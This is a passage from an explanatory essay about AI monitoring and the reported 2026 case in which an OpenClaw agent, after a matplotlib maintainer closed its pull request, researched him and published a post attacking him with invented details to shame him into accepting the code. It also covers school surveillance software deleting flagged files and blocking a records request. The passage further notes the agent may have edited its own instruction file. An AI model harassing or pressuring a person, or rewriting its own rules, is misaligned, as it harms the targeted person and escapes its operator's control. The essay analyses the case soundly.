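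Acting on a false alarm can also destroy the evidence that it was false. In Lawrence, Gaggle wrongly flagged one class's photographs as nudity and deleted them from the students' online storage. Only students who had kept copies on their own devices could show that the flag was wrong.

The Lawrence students' allegations include a real counterpart to the journalist who reports on the guard. They say Gaggle blocked an email containing a records request, according to the AI Incident Database's *Lawrence Public Schools (USD 497)*. If they are right, the software obstructed an inquiry in a district where its monitoring was in dispute. A filter can do this without any goal of protecting itself, because it can block a critic's message merely for the words in it. Student journalists persuaded the school to exempt their files from monitoring. That protects reporting, but somebody must decide who counts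 as a journalist, and an exempt student could still write a real threat. In August 2025 a group of students sued the district. Their complaint alleges "drag-net searches" of people who were not suspected of anything, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*.

### The agent and the volunteer

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had turned down its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. He described the incident in a series of four posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

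The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers, often with little supervision. The agent proposed replacing one function with a faster equivalent in three places, which by its own measurements cut the running time by 36 per cent. Shambaugh closed the request. The project requires a human who understands each change, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than he would have spent doing it. The maintainers later decided that they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone, because the gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine.

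The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words that had Shambaugh's name in the title. It had searched the internet for personal information about him and gone through his contributions, where it found that he had submitted similar speed-ups himself. In the post, the agent called him a hypocrite and his decision prejudice. It described him as an insecure man who felt threatened by AI, "lashed out" and was trying to protect "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh says that it presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post in a comment on the closed request that ended "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

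A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists the closed request as an "obstacle" and the first post as a "counterattack". A note above the commands for searching Shambaugh's history reads "Research the target", and one of the lessons at the end is "Fight back". The agent later apologised, but the attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, generally when the commenters had followed a link directly to its post.

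### Whether the rejection was an attack

The agent was right that Shambaugh closed its request because an AI had submitted it. That complaint would remain even if the invented details and the guesses about his motives were corrected. Whether he wronged the agent depends on whether an AI is entitled to have its code judged on merit alone. In an interview with Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh agreed that it would be bad to reject a class of people this way, but he thinks we can't apply the same standard to a machine playing a role. If volunteers may decide whose work they accept, the agent lost nothing it had a right to, and there was no attack to counter. The commenters who took its side may have assumed a different entitlement.

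Even an unfair rejection would not have made the post an act of defence. The request was already closed, and an account of Shambaugh's insecurities couldn't protect the agent from anything. Shambaugh believes the aim was to shame him into accepting the code. So the agent's goal was at fault as well as the definition. In laboratory tests, agents that misbehaved under threat mostly did so without calling anyone an aggressor, whereas this one used the language of war throughout its second post. But it wrote that post after the attack, and "counterattack" may have been only a later justification for trying to remove an obstacle.

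The agent's instructions contained something close to a defence exception. OpenClaw agents have a personality file called SOUL.md, and Shambaugh reprints this agent's file, which its operator eventually released. The file included the lines "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and "Push back when necessary." It defined neither bullying nor necessity, so the agent had to judge both for itself. The file's "Only Real Rule" prohibited being an asshole and leaking private information. The agent could also edit the file, and the operator did not know when the instruction not to stand down was added. The agent may therefore have written part of its own exception, much as an optimizer could widen its own mandate.

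To test whether these lines caused the attack, someone would have to run the same agent many times with and without them. The operator had also switched between models from several companies, and nobody has established which model wrote the post.

### What nobody knows about the operator

The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, then came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" and apologized if it had harmed Shambaugh. He said he gave the agent very little guidance, usually in short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". He denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. His statement, as reprinted by Shambaugh, includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the lines around it suggest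 that he left out a "not".

Shambaugh considered three explanations and put a probability on each.

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | 75% | The research and long posts came too fast for a person to have done by hand; the personality file fits the behaviour |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | He is anonymous, could send messages at any time and waited six days to come forward |
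| A person wrote the post or prompted it in a chat | 5% | No such attack had happened before; people often pose as agents |

These odds are Shambaugh's judgement, and he had no logs beyond the agent's public activity. He found that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. Nobody could have steered the agent throughout, but ordering the attack would have taken only one message. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* is more sceptical and writes of an "alleged AI agent". It notes that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, clearly came from people pretending to be AI.

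Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account is now inactive. He thinks it makes little difference to the public whether the operator ordered the attack, because software that harasses people is dangerous either way. But it matters a good deal for the meaning of "aggressor". If the operator asked for the attack, "counterattack" may have been the operator's idea, and the episode would be poor evidence of what an AI agent treats as an attack.
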